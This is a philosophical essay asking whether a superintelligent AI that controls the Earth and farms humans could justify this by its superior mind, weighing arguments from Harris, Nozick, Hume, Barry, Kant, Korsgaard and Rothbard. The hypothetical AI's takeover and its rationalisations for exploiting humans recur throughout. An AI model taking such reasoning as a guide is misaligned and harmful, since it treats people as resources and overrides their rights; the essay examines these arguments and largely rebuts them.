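# Could a Superior AI Rightly Farm Humans? Reason, Free Will and Moral Status

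## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Humans breed, confine and kill animals for food and other products, and many who defend the practice point to something animals lack, such as reason, a moral sense or free will. It seems that any being whose mind exceeds the human mind by as much as the human mind exceeds a cow's could use the same defence for farming humans. Whether the defence would be a good one depends on moral status, which is whether, and how much, a being matters for its own sake.

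Suppose a superintelligent AI, one far better than any human at intellectual work in general, comes to control the Earth and keeps people as people keep cattle. It breeds them for useful traits, houses them in fenced settlements with good food and medicine, and kills each one painlessly at thirty for a compound in their tissue. One woman asks what gives it the right to do this. The AI replies that its mind is as far above hers as hers is above a cow's, and that her ancestors thought a gap of that size justified farming cattle.

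In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in 1863 by the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected domesticated humans to live better than wild ones. He also thought that machines could not kill and eat people as people do sheep, because machines would need human hands to build, feed and mend them. He conceded that this dependence might end if machines ever learned to reproduce without help, and his argument gives no reason why a machine that could manage alone ought to spare anyone. Animal advocates have recently brought the comparison back into public debate, among them Lindsey Soffes in Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026).

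People who discuss such cases often fail to separate three questions: whether an AI could farm humans, whether it would, and whether it would be right to. The first question is about capability and control. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) partly addresses it by suggesting that a superintelligent AI might one day create and manipulate simpler agents, artificial or biological, much as humans design farms and experiments around animals.

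There is little evidence for predicting what an AI would do. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might adopt towards humans. One is that it would treat us roughly as it hopes its own successors will treat it. Another is that it would grant fewer rights and resources to less sentient species. Van Belle has high confidence in both, though they favour different treatment of humans, and says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

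The question is whether a superior being that farmed humans would be acting within its rights or wronging them. Even a perfect forecast of its behavior would not answer this, just as predicting exactly how a slave trader would treat his captives would not show what he was entitled to do.

### Moral status, and who has it

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum say in *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a being has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. A person needs no justification to cut a fingernail and throw it away, but does need one to do the same to a being with even very low moral status.

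The words "for its own sake" matter because there can be reasons to treat a being well that concern only others. Kant objected to cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat other people. On that reasoning, a man who beats his dog does something objectionable, but the dog has no moral status, since the objection is entirely on behalf of humans. Similarly, an AI that treated humans gently only to keep up good habits for its dealings with other AIs would have reasons to be kind to us but would owe us nothing.

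Philosophers disagree about what moral status means in practice. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them a being has moral status if its pleasures, pains and other interests must be counted in that total. Their opponents think that some reasons to respect a being come before any calculation of total welfare, and that anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs that being in particular.

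A *moral agent* is a being that can have duties, and a *moral patient* is one to whom others can have them. An ordinary adult is both. A newborn baby is only a patient, because its parents owe it care but it has no duties yet. Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out that the reasons that come with moral status apply to every moral agent, and they mention an intelligent Martian alongside humans. So if humans have moral status, the AI in the example has reason to respect it, provided that the AI is an agent. If it is not, its farms are a catastrophe, like a plague, but nobody has done wrong. The rest of the discussion assumes that the superior being can understand and act on moral reasons, as a being that demands to know what it is entitled to do presumably can.

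*Sentience* is the most familiar ground for counting something as a moral patient. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) distinguishes it from consciousness. A being is conscious if it has experiences of any kind, and sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it, as being scalded feels bad to a dog. Registering heat, as a thermostat does, is not enough for sentience.

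In philosophy, a *person* is a being with the capacities that give full moral status, usually taken to be reason and the ability to answer for one's conduct. A person need not be human. An alien that made promises, generally kept them and could explain why it had broken one would be a strong candidate. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, uses the term in a demanding sense, in which a person normally deserves to be treated as the equal of every other person.

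A being may be a person without being sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the American political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society needs two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes a life worth living. They argue that an AI with no feelings could in principle have both, and would then be a person. Schwitzgebel assumes the opposite, that an AI without any conscious experience falls far short of personhood. The disagreement matters more for the AI's status than for ours, because humans have both feelings and the moral powers. A machine could therefore be our intellectual superior while people still disputed whether it had any moral status at all.

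### Rights, inviolability and thresholds

A *right*, as used here, limits what others may do to its holder even when overriding it would bring more good overall. If a healthy visitor to a hospital has a right to life in this sense, a surgeon may not kill him to transplant his organs into five patients who would otherwise die.

*Inviolability* is the strength of that protection. Few philosophers treat it as absolute. On the standard account, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe it, one may not kill a person to save one or several others, but killing might be permissible to save a very large number, and even then there would be something to regret. Some reasons, such as the pleasure somebody would get from killing a person, carry no weight at all against the victim's life. A rabbit has weaker protection, if it has any, and many people accept its death in a medical experiment that would be monstrous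 with a human subject. The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan has described one way to draw the line, on which a person's rights may not be overridden just to produce more good overall, while the treatment of lesser beings depends only on the overall good, including their own.

Farming here means breeding, confining and killing beings, or taking products from them, for the keeper's benefit and without their consent. This is very different from sacrificing one being to save many. A being with anything like the inviolability people ordinarily claim for themselves would have a right not to be farmed. To justify farming humans, the AI therefore has to show that they are less inviolable than they think, at least in relation to the AI.

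A *threshold* is a level of some capacity at which moral status changes. Voting ages work similarly. An eighteen-year-old and a sixty-year-old have one vote each, however much more the older one knows about politics. If full status comes from the capacity to value things, then on a threshold view a being that can recognise only one value, and only rarely, has the same status as a being that recognises hundreds. The alternative is a *scalar* view, on which status rises with the capacity. Shelly Kagan, for instance, thinks an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

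Many theories combine the two. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls a view "hybrid" if it has different tiers and only some of them admit of degrees. One such view gives equal status to everyone above a threshold of personhood and places the animals below it on a sliding scale. This is probably close to what most people believe, and it favors humans. But Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that a threshold view leaves open whether more complex capacities could ground an even higher status.

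### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Much of what follows depends on the difference between a sufficient and a necessary condition. Saying that reason is *sufficient* for a right means that every being with reason has the right, while saying that it is *necessary* means that no being without reason has the right. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. If cows lack reason and adult humans have it, the two claims have the following implications.

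| Claim | Adult human | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| Reason is sufficient for a right against farming | Has the right | Undecided: it may have the right on some other ground |
| Reason is necessary for a right against farming | Undecided: something further may be required | Has no such right |
| Reason is both | Has the right | Has no such right |

Warren Quinn claimed that the capacity to will is sufficient for rights of respect. Jaworska says the same of the capacity to care about something, as distinct from merely wanting it, but adds that this capacity may not be necessary for full status. Rawls held that the two moral powers are necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society. Kant thought that beings without autonomy may be used as mere means, so on his view autonomy is also necessary.

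A farmer who justifies slaughter by the cow's lack of reason must claim that reason is necessary for a right against being farmed, because if it were only sufficient, the cow might have that right on other grounds. The AI needs a more ambitious necessity claim, that a right against being farmed *by it* requires something humans do not have. Its own extraordinary mind may well give it rights, but that has no bearing on whether humans have rights too. The humans need a sufficiency claim, that something they already have is enough for the right. A person who wants to go on eating beef and also to refuse the AI on grounds of reason must claim that reason is both necessary and sufficient, and it is not obvious that an argument for one supports the other.

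A capacity that is sufficient for some moral status may not be sufficient for a right against being farmed. On most views, sentience is sufficient for some moral status. Cows are sentient, yet people farm them in enormous numbers, often while agreeing that it would be wrong to torment them. So the humans in the settlement gain very little if the AI concedes only that they matter morally. They need a capacity that is sufficient for a right against being farmed, and that right must hold against every agent, including one far superior to them.

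### Two ways of being superior

The AI's comparison between its mind, a woman's and a cow's can mean that it is superior to the woman in *degree*, with more of what she already has, such as a better memory, quicker inference and a longer view of consequences. It can also mean that the AI is superior in *kind* because it has something she lacks altogether.

In Schwitzgebel's examples, an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human would exceed us in degree. An AI might also exceed us in kind, by being capable of achievements and relationships that we could not conceive of. We could not notice that we lacked them, just as a sea turtle cannot notice that it lacks cryptocurrency. It is hard to say whether a large enough difference of degree becomes one of kind, and people disagree about which sort separates humans from cattle.

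What the AI has to prove depends on whether it is superior in degree or in kind. If it is superior only in degree, humans still have reason, but less of it, and the AI must persuade us that the amount matters even among beings who all have plenty. If it is superior in kind, it can say that humans lack what rights depend on. We would struggle to check this claim, because we could not understand what we lacked. But a difference in treatment still requires a *relevant* difference between the beings, as Schwitzgebel insists in another context, and a capacity does not become morally relevant just because humans cannot understand it.

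Schwitzgebel separates three things that might ground moral status: the richness of a being's pleasures and pains, its rationality, and its capacity for activities such as friendship, art and political life. Humans appear to lead every other species on Earth in all three, so nobody has had to choose between them. But an AI could far surpass us in one and lack another entirely.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) treats this as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental pursuit. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed by computer that the proof is correct. AI is therefore superior to humans in at least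 parts of mathematics, but its superiority in every capacity that might matter morally is only assumed for the sake of the argument.

The main positions on what such a being could do to us are these:

- If superior capacities entitle humans to farm animals, they would entitle a superior being to farm humans.
- Reason and free will are enough for rights, whatever else another being may have.
- There could be a moral status above that of persons, and a superior being might hold it.
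- The capacity to suffer is what counts, and a lesser intellect does not make a being's pain matter less.
- Everyone above a certain threshold has equal rights, however far above it some of them are.
- Humans have their status because they are human, including those who lack reason.
- Even a being of higher status would have no right to farm those below it.

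## The argument that a superior being could be entitled to farm us

When the AI in the example reminds the woman of her ancestors' cattle, it is relying on a short argument, most of which she may already accept:

1. Humans are entitled to farm animals.
2. What entitles them is that their mental capacities far exceed those of animals.
3. If a gap of that sort entitles humans to farm animals, it entitles any being to farm those on the lower side of such a gap.
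4. A superior being's mental capacities would exceed those of humans by a gap of the same sort.
5. So a superior being would be entitled to farm humans.

This is the *consistency argument*. If its four premises are true, its conclusion must be true. The AI accepts the premises and draws the conclusion.

Most people who have used the argument wanted to end livestock farming, and they rejected its conclusion to show that one of its premises was false. John Harris, one of a group of young Oxford philosophers who took up the cause of animals around 1970, imagined visitors from another planet who felt as superior to people as people feel to animals. "Would they have the right to treat you as you treat animals", he asked, in a passage that Keith Burgess-Jackson reproduces in *The Argument from Superior Aliens' Invasion*. Harris expected his readers to answer no. Readers who do, and who also accept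 premises 3 and 4, have to give up premise 2, because having a superior mind evidently doesn't entitle a being to farm others.

This removes one defence of farming but does not quite prove that farming is wrong. A farmer who gives up premise 2 may still say that God gave people dominion over animals, or that people cannot stay healthy without meat. To reach his conclusion, Harris must also claim that no other defence succeeds.

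### Which belief to give up

Burgess-Jackson reduces the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true:

- No morally relevant difference between humans and animals would justify humans in eating animals without also justifying superior aliens in eating humans.
- It is wrong for superior aliens to eat humans.
- It is not wrong for humans to eat animals.

Anyone who accepts two of these three claims must reject the third. Harris rejects the claim that eating animals is not wrong. The Boston University philosopher Michael Martin rejects the claim that there is no relevant difference. Burgess-Jackson asks whether anyone rejects the claim that the aliens would be acting wrongly. The AI rejects it, and its position is as logically consistent as Harris's.

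In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick points out that an argument from consistency reveals a conflict between two views but doesn't establish which one to change. He imagines a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the only place where he can swing it, so the swing will smash its skull. The man takes no pleasure in killing the cow, but touching his toes instead would be less fun. Nozick asks what principle would permit killing a cow for the extra pleasure of eating it but forbid killing it for the extra pleasure of the swing. Someone who cannot find one might stop eating beef, or might decide that there was nothing wrong with swinging the bat.

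In practice people give up whichever belief they hold less firmly. Nearly everyone is surer that farming humans would be wrong than of any theory about beef, so Harris's use of the argument tends to persuade people and the AI's does not. The AI can point out that the beings who are certain of this are the ones it wants to eat, but this is a weak objection. Slaves had an interest in believing that slavery was wrong, and they were right. People who eat beef also have an interest in the question.

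### The search for a relevant difference

Premise 3 rests on a principle from Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, a relevant difference between them must ground the difference in status. Schwitzgebel and Garza use this principle to argue that some possible AIs would deserve similar consideration to humans, because they would not differ from humans in any relevant respect. They also derive a "Difference Test" from it. Anyone who ranks one being above another should be able to name the relevant difference, and someone who cannot is open to suspicion of bias.

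Under the principle, a cattle farmer cannot say that a gap between minds matters only when his own mind is the superior one. Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If they are right, neither the AI's silicon nor the farmer's flesh and blood directly affects their moral status.

But the principle only rules out a difference in status without a relevant difference between the beings. It does not imply that every difference brings a difference in status. An AI that can hold a whole library in mind at once certainly differs from the woman, but it has yet to show that this is the kind of difference that could take away one of her rights.

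In the 1970s the philosopher Richard Rorty gave his first-year students at Princeton a harder version of the test. Aliens far more intelligent than humans land on Earth to eat people, and the students had to find an argument for sparing humans that would persuade the aliens but would not also apply to cattle. In *Richard Rorty*, a blog post written after Rorty's death, the economist Greg Mankiw (2007) recalled that the assignment made him a vegetarian for several weeks. He admitted that he went back to meat because he put the question out of his mind, not because he had found a good answer.

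The obvious objections to being farmed don't succeed. Humans feel pain and want to go on living, but so do cattle, and although humans are intelligent, the aliens are more so. A successful objection has to rest on something that humans share with the aliens and that cattle lack.

Martin appealed to personhood in his reply to Harris, which comes from an essay that Animal Ethics (2009), Burgess-Jackson's blog, identifies as *A Critique of Moral Vegetarianism* (1976). He argued that most humans are persons, and so presumably are all of Harris's aliens, while most animals probably are not. If the right to life is based on personhood, a person can consistently eat animals and condemn the aliens. Martin assumed that people would kill the animals painlessly, so his defence would not excuse most modern farms.

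Others have looked for the difference in what humans do together. Peter Fosl (2007), answering Rorty's question on a website where philosophers answer the public, suggested that our ability to argue our case to the aliens might be enough by itself. So might our sciences, friendships and families, if the aliens could see how much these matter to us. Fosl does not think this justifies eating beef, because cattle have social relationships too, and he mostly refuses to eat them. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a reply to a version of the argument about animal experiments, distinguishes two kinds of visitor. Amoral visitors, like a lion with a gazelle, could not even ask whether they were doing wrong. Visitors with moral principles might care more that humans share those principles than that humans are less clever.

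Rhys Southan, in *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* (2015), thinks the comparison is unfair because people are meant to imagine themselves in a cow's place while keeping their human minds. Southan says that cows and pigs suffer in a slaughterhouse, but without the existential anguish that humans would feel there. This probably explains some of the horror that the story arouses, but not all of it. If the AI in the example hid the date of death from everyone in the settlement, there would be no anguish, and most people would still think the killing was wrong.

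Southan, a former vegan, also argues that the comparison still applies to people who give up animal products. Aliens who treated humans as vegans treat wild animals would not farm us, but they could take all our crops, knock down our cities to build their own, and poison us as pests when we came back for food. Patrick Morrello replied in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that widespread veganism would greatly reduce the harm even if it did not end it, which seems a fair answer on behalf of vegans. Southan's point still matters for what humans could claim from a superior being, because a right not to be farmed would do little for people whom the AI starved by accident.

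Morrello's letter also raises a difficulty for anyone who draws a line with humans and aliens on one side and cattle on the other. The aliens' awareness might lie on a different dimension from ours, and be as far above ours as ours is above a lamb's. There would then be a second line, with aliens on one side and humans and cattle on the other.

### Nozick's three statuses

Nozick had considered this possibility in 1974. He asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals, and whether they would then be justified in using us for their own ends. He described a hierarchy with three statuses:

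- **Status 1:** nobody may sacrifice or harm the being for any other organism's sake.
- **Status 2:** others may sacrifice or harm the being, but only for the sake of beings higher on the scale.
- **Status 3:** others may sacrifice or harm the being for the sake of beings at its own level or higher.

People who eat meat and believe in human rights tend to assume that animals have status 3 and humans have status 1. That leaves status 2 empty, and Nozick suggested that we might have it. We would then be forbidden to use one another, as most of us believe we are, but a being above us would be free to use us.

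Evidence against this is hard to find, because a being with status 2 that has never met anything higher will seem to have status 1. A captain posted to a remote island with a few privates might conclude that nobody can give orders to captains. Everything that happened there would support his conclusion until a general arrived. Similarly, Nozick says, the hierarchical theory and the theory of absolute human rights have the same implications for every situation people have faced, and differ only over imaginary cases, such as a visit from superior beings.

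Most people would say that the aliens in the imaginary cases may not eat us. Nozick worries that such cases did not shape our moral views, so we should not expect to find them easy to decide. This weakens one reply to the AI, that people believe deeply in human rights, because they would believe in them just as deeply if they had status 2 and had never met their superiors. It still gives no reason to believe that humans have status 2.

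The hierarchy also affects what humans may do to each other. If we have status 2, a man who rounded up his neighbours for his own profit would wrong them. It is less clear that he would wrong them by rounding them up for the AI, and Nozick left that question open.

He then imagined visitors who claim authority on moral questions. As children they pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and then through fourteen more that they cannot explain to us. They say that with maturity they have come to see something they did not see as children, that it is permissible to sacrifice humans for their own well-being, or at least to preserve their own higher capacities.

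Nozick gave two opposing responses. The first is that a later stage is not always a better one, since people usually have to pass through all the others to reach senility. The second is that we know we are fallible, and it would be unsettling to learn that beings more advanced than us disagreed. The visitors' word seems to me to deserve little weight on this point, because they would benefit from it and nobody could check it. A computer was able to confirm every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for people who could never have found it, but there is no comparable way to check a claim to moral insight.

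### "Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people"

Even if the AI did have a higher status than the people in the settlement, it would still need a principle for deciding when to sacrifice them. Nozick discussed one that many people might apply to animals, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this principle, nobody may use or sacrifice a human for the benefit of others, but people may use or sacrifice an animal only if the benefits to humans or other animals outweigh its loss.

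The formula has some appeal as a middle way. Nozick reasoned that there ought to be a moral status between that of a person and that of a stone, and animals seem to have it. Utilitarianism assumes that only happiness matters and that individuals are interchangeable. Both assumptions seem false of persons, but one might think they hold for animals.

If the formula is moved up one level, it becomes utilitarianism for humans and Kantianism for AIs. This would be grim for humans, but the AI still could not do whatever it liked. Killing a person at thirty takes away perhaps fifty good years, and the compound in that person's tissue would have to do more good than those years. If the AI merely liked the taste, or could make the compound another way almost as easily, the killing would be wrong under the formula. Nozick judged our farming of animals by a similar comparison. He believed that Americans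 could eat just as healthily without meat for no more money, and concluded that the extra pleasure of eating meat did not justify killing animals. So a person can accept premise 2's ranking of minds and still think that most farming is wrong.

Nozick did not accept the formula. It would forbid causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from agony, and he found that hard to believe. It would also give animals almost no protection if humans gained more from each sacrifice than the animal lost. An AI with vast capacities for pleasure might likewise gain more from sacrificing us than we would lose.

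David Wendler's *A Test of 'Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People'* (2021) examined what the formula would allow in medical research. A rule that only compares totals would let a scientist inflict agony on one monkey if this spared enough people a mild headache. Wendler concluded that at least some side constraints, the kind of limit that a right imposes, also protect sentient animals. The formula is therefore mistaken. Kahane and Caviola's *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022), a review of psychological studies, reports that most people seem to agree, though they think the constraints protecting animals are much weaker than those protecting humans.

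If Wendler is right, a superior being could not justify its treatment of humans solely by adding up harms and benefits, because humans, like the animals we farm, are sentient. But such weak constraints would not stop an AI from farming us, just as they do not stop us from farming animals.

### The argument from power

A superior being might reach the same conclusion without mentioning cattle. Some philosophers think of justice as a bargain among parties who can help or hurt one another. Each agrees not to attack the others because it gains from their restraint. If one party is so strong that the others can neither harm it nor offer it anything it could not take, it has no reason to join the bargain, and on this view it owes them no justice.

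David Hume drew this consequence in 1751. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights against us. If we put the AI in our place and humans in theirs, this argument is in one way more threatening than the argument from consistency. The woman lacks the power to make trouble for the AI, and she cannot answer the argument by pointing to her reason, because Hume's creatures had reason too.

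A right that depends on this seems odd. If the people in the settlement discovered how to cut off the AI's electricity, they would gain rights, and they would lose them when the AI installed a backup generator.

Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a version of this argument that goes back to Thomas Hobbes. On this view, visiting aliens and humans could kill each other for their own benefit without doing wrong until the two sides had formed a social contract. Schwitzgebel and Garza call the extreme forms of such views obviously odious. Most readers will agree, but they are appealing to intuition, and a being that saw nothing wrong with farming us might not share that intuition.

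Brian Barry offers more of an argument in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his *Theories of Justice* (1989). He accepts that Hume's conditions explain well when people actually restrain themselves. They account for the killing and enslavement of defeated peoples, for what European settlers did to the native peoples of North America and Australia, and for how humans treat animals. But explaining conduct does not justify it, and if Hume's conditions determined what justice requires, a sufficiently powerful conqueror would have done his victims no injustice. Barry therefore distinguishes a bargain that each party would be rational to strike from an arrangement that could survive impartial judgement.

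To get an impartial judgement, Barry adapts Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Barry sees no reason in principle to leave animals out. Representatives of every sentient species could negotiate aboard Noah's Ark, none knowing which species it belonged to. Barry had animals in mind, but the negotiation could also include a superior being. That being could not use its power to bargain, because no party would know that the power was its own. A negotiator who might turn out to be one of thousands of people due to die at thirty would have a strong reason to rule out the AI's farm.

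The device does not guarantee this result. Barry notes that ignorance makes the parties' choice impartial but does not determine what they choose, and they could still agree on different rules for different groups. Negotiators who thought a superior being's life enormously more valuable might accept the risk of becoming livestock. So Barry gives a good reason to think that power alone entitles the AI to nothing, but the AI can still appeal to its superior capacities.

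### Which premise to reject

The main positions on what a superior being could do to us respond to the consistency argument at different steps, and some of the responses mean that the cattle farmer can no longer use his own defence.

| Someone who believes that... | can answer that... | Room for farming animals? |
|---|---|---|
| reason and free will are enough for rights | premise 2 is false: what matters is whether a being has these capacities, not how far others exceed it | Only if animals lack these capacities and have no right on other grounds |
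| everyone above a threshold has equal rights | premise 4 is false: humans and the superior being are both above the line, so the gap between them is not of the same sort | Yes, if animals are below the line and the line is necessary for the right |
| humans have their status because they are human | premise 2 is false: the size of the mental gap was never the reason | Yes, if being human is necessary for the right |
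| the capacity to suffer is what counts | premise 2 is false, and usually premise 1 as well | Little or none |
| even a higher status gives no right to farm those below | premise 2 is false: superiority of any size does not entitle anyone to farm | Not on the ground of superior minds |
| there could be a status above that of persons | premise 4 may be true, and the conclusion with it | Yes, at the risk of having to accept the AI's farm |

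## The reply that reason and free will are enough for rights

The woman in the settlement can answer the AI without claiming to be its equal:

1. Any being with reason and free will has a right not to be farmed, and this right holds against every moral agent.
2. Humans have reason and free will.
3. So humans have this right against every moral agent, including the AI.
4. If the AI has some further capacity that humans lack, humans still have reason and free will.
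5. So no further capacity can entitle the AI to farm humans.

The AI treats moral status as a ranking, in which what a being may do depends on who stands below it. In this reply, the woman treats it as a requirement that a being either meets or fails to meet, just as a child who is tall enough for a fairground ride is still tall enough when someone taller joins the queue. She can therefore agree that the AI reasons faster than she does, forgets nothing, and has a capacity she cannot conceive of, and still claim rights.

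Step 4 is hard to dispute, so the AI has to challenge step 1 or step 2. It can challenge step 1 by saying that reason gives a being rights only against others of the same rank, which is Nozick's suggestion that humans may have status 2. Or it can deny step 2 and say that humans don't really have free will.

People sometimes weaken this reply by combining it with the view it opposes, that superior beings may use inferior ones. *How Rights Apply To Humans, Animals, Ai & Aliens* (2025), an unsigned page from an online course, says that AIs or aliens with moral agency may not dominate humans, just as geniuses may not enslave people of average intelligence. But it first says that humans may use animals because humans are "superior in kind", and the AI says the same about itself. The course's later principle, that every being capable of moral agency has rights, doesn't need the claim of superiority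 and is stronger without it.

That principle still needs a defence, and philosophers have offered at least three.

### Kant on persons and things

Immanuel Kant divided beings into persons and things according to whether they have reason, regardless of species. He held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and that beings without reason have value only as means to what persons want.

In an essay on the beginnings of human history, Kant imagined the first man to tell a sheep that nature had given it its pelt for his use, not its own. Korsgaard (2012) points out in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that Kant linked that moment with humans' realisation that they must treat each other as ends. The AI's speech to the woman is much like the man's speech to the sheep, but on Kant's view the AI is mistaken because it is talking to a rational being.

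Korsgaard describes reason in Kant's sense as the ability to reflect on the reasons for one's beliefs and actions and to decide whether they are good ones, which is different from intelligence. A hungry cow walks to the trough, but a hungry woman can ask whether her hunger is a good enough reason to take the last of the bread, and may decide that it isn't. An AI that proves theorems that no human mathematician can prove is more intelligent than she is, but this does not show that it has more of the capacity Kant cared about, or even that it has any.

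Kant denied rights to cattle on two grounds. He thought that rights exist to protect each person's freedom to choose a way of life, and cattle do not choose theirs. He also thought that owing somebody a duty means being constrained by that person's will. When Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, for example, only he can release her from the promise. On Kant's view, rational beings can bind one another even without a promise, because they all will a law that forbids using any of them as a mere means. The woman can take part in making such a law, while a cow cannot, and she could also hold the AI to a promise it made her or release it.

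This kind of reciprocity does not depend on strength. Hume thought humans would owe no justice to rational creatures too weak to resist them, but on Kant's view such creatures would have the same rights as anyone else.

Kant would also have condemned arrangements much gentler than the AI's farm. As Korsgaard explains, he thought that everybody is born with a right to be free, and that nobody is free while subject to someone else's choices. People lack this freedom if they keep their lives and possessions only because somebody stronger chooses to leave them alone. So if the AI stopped killing people at thirty and let them do as they pleased, it would still be in the wrong until they had rights they could enforce against it. It is hard to see how humans could enforce such rights against a being so much more powerful, unless it helped to build institutions that it could not override.

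### Whether Korsgaard's argument would bind an AI

The AI might object that Kant just declares reason to be specially valuable. Korsgaard thinks this misreads him, since Kant doubted that humans have direct insight into what is intrinsically valuable. Besides, a being can be valuable without anyone having to respect its choices. People might cherish a prince, or someone they believe is their god in human form, as they would a precious object, and never let him do anything he chooses. An AI could cherish its humans in the same way.

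On Korsgaard's reading, Kant's argument is about what anyone who makes a rational choice has to presuppose:

1. A rational being pursues an end only if, on reflection, it takes the end to be good.
2. To call an end good is to imply that every rational being has some reason to promote it.
3. Most of the things people pursue are good only for them. A gardener grows vegetables because she likes growing them.
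4. When she nevertheless treats her project as good absolutely, she treats herself as mattering absolutely. In Kant's terms, she regards herself as an end in itself.
5. Every other rational being regards itself in this way on the same ground, so she must accept that they are ends in themselves too.

Suppose the AI has considered whether the compound in human tissue is worth having and concluded that it is. The compound is good only for the AI, so by treating getting it as important, the AI treats itself as important. If its reason for doing so is that it is a rational being with ends of its own, the same reason applies to the woman, and the AI cannot consistently use her as a mere means.

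The argument would not apply to an AI that pursued the compound without ever asking whether it had good reason to, but such an AI would not be a moral agent.

A more reflective AI could reject the second step. It might say that its desire for the compound gives it a reason to kill the woman, that her desire to live gives her a reason to run away, and that neither has any reason to care about the other's ends. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant's argument assumes reasons are "public", meaning that they have force for all rational beings. She defends this assumption in other works, but she addresses this argument to readers who already accept that people have claims on one another, and a farming AI may not accept that.

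Without public reasons, though, the AI could no longer tell the woman that she has any reason to put up with the farm. At most it could say that it does nothing wrong by farming her, but by the same logic it would not be wrong for her to wreck its power supply.

The AI could also accept that reasons are public but dispute the last step's claim about why it values itself. Perhaps it values itself for its superior mind, which the woman lacks. Korsgaard's own revision of Kant suggests a way to test this. She thinks that people value themselves as beings for whom things can be good or bad, a group that includes animals. Her reason is that food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for people as living creatures, not merely as reasoners. By the same test, the AI would have to show that its ends matter to it *because* its mind is superior. This might be true of its pleasure in proofs no human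 could follow, but it is less likely to be true of its wish to go on existing.

If the AI bases moral status on being the greatest mind around, it must also accept that a still greater AI could rightly farm it. It could instead set the threshold at its own level, but it would then have to explain why the line falls exactly there. So Korsgaard's argument gives a reflective AI a serious reason to respect humans, provided it accepts that one being's reasons can bear on another.

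Kant's view would also protect the AI if it could reflect on its reasons. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* similarly concludes that synthetic humans with reason and personhood would have the same moral status as ordinary humans, because Kant's principle covers all rational beings. People who appealed to Kant against the AI could not then put it to work without its consent or delete it when it became inconvenient.

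### Natural rights, and Rothbard's Martians

Natural-rights theorists derive rights from human nature. In *Revisiting Animal "Rights"*, Machan (2007) traces his view to John Locke and says that the novelist Ayn Rand and Nozick both based human rights on the idea that humans are by nature moral agents. A moral agent can act well or badly, and rights mark out the room it needs to do so without others interfering. A man who locks his neighbour in a cellar hurts her and also takes away her chance to make anything of her own life, good or bad.

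Machan's idea of agency is less intellectual than Kant's. Machan defines humans as animals that can think abstractly, but says moral agency requires only intentional action based on judgements, which may be quite unexamined. A reckless driver may not be reasoning about much, yet people rightly hold him responsible.

According to Machan, cattle fail even this test. He accepts that some higher primates show sensibilities like those of moral agents, but not responsibility, guilt or pride. He says that giving animals human rights is like adding a third storey to a building that has no first. He concludes only that nobody has shown that animals have such rights, and does not try to prove that they lack them.

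An AI that could choose between right and wrong would seem to have rights on this account. But Machan remarks that the concept of intelligence depends on the concept of a living human brain, which would rule out intelligent machines and intelligent Martians. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI systems prove famous theorems, and his argument about rights doesn't depend on it.

The economist Murray Rothbard gave a longer list of capacities in *The Ethics of Liberty*, in a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *The "Rights" of Animals*. He wrote that people have rights because they can choose consciously, because to survive they must use their minds to adopt goals and learn about the world, and because they communicate and take part in the division of labour. He thought that no other animal does these things, and saw "rough justice" in the quip that people will recognise the rights of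 animals when animals petition for them. The people in the settlement could petition the AI, so they would meet that condition.

But Rothbard also claimed that rights are relative to the human species. He thought that a wolf that eats a lamb is following the law of its own survival and is not an evil aggressor, and he thought the same of humans who eat cows. Read strictly, his claim defeats the woman's reply, because if rights apply only between humans, an AI that farms humans no more violates rights than the wolf does.

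Rothbard's discussion of Martians fits the reply better. He thought Martians would presumably have the same rights as humans if they were conscious and rational, and could communicate with humans and join in the division of labour. An AI with these abilities would presumably have these rights too, so rights seem to depend on capacities rather than species.

Rothbard then made an exception for Martians who, like vampires, could exist only by feeding on human blood. However intelligent they were, he argued, humans could not regard them as having human rights. He said they would be our deadly enemies because of the needs of their nature, not because of any wickedness.

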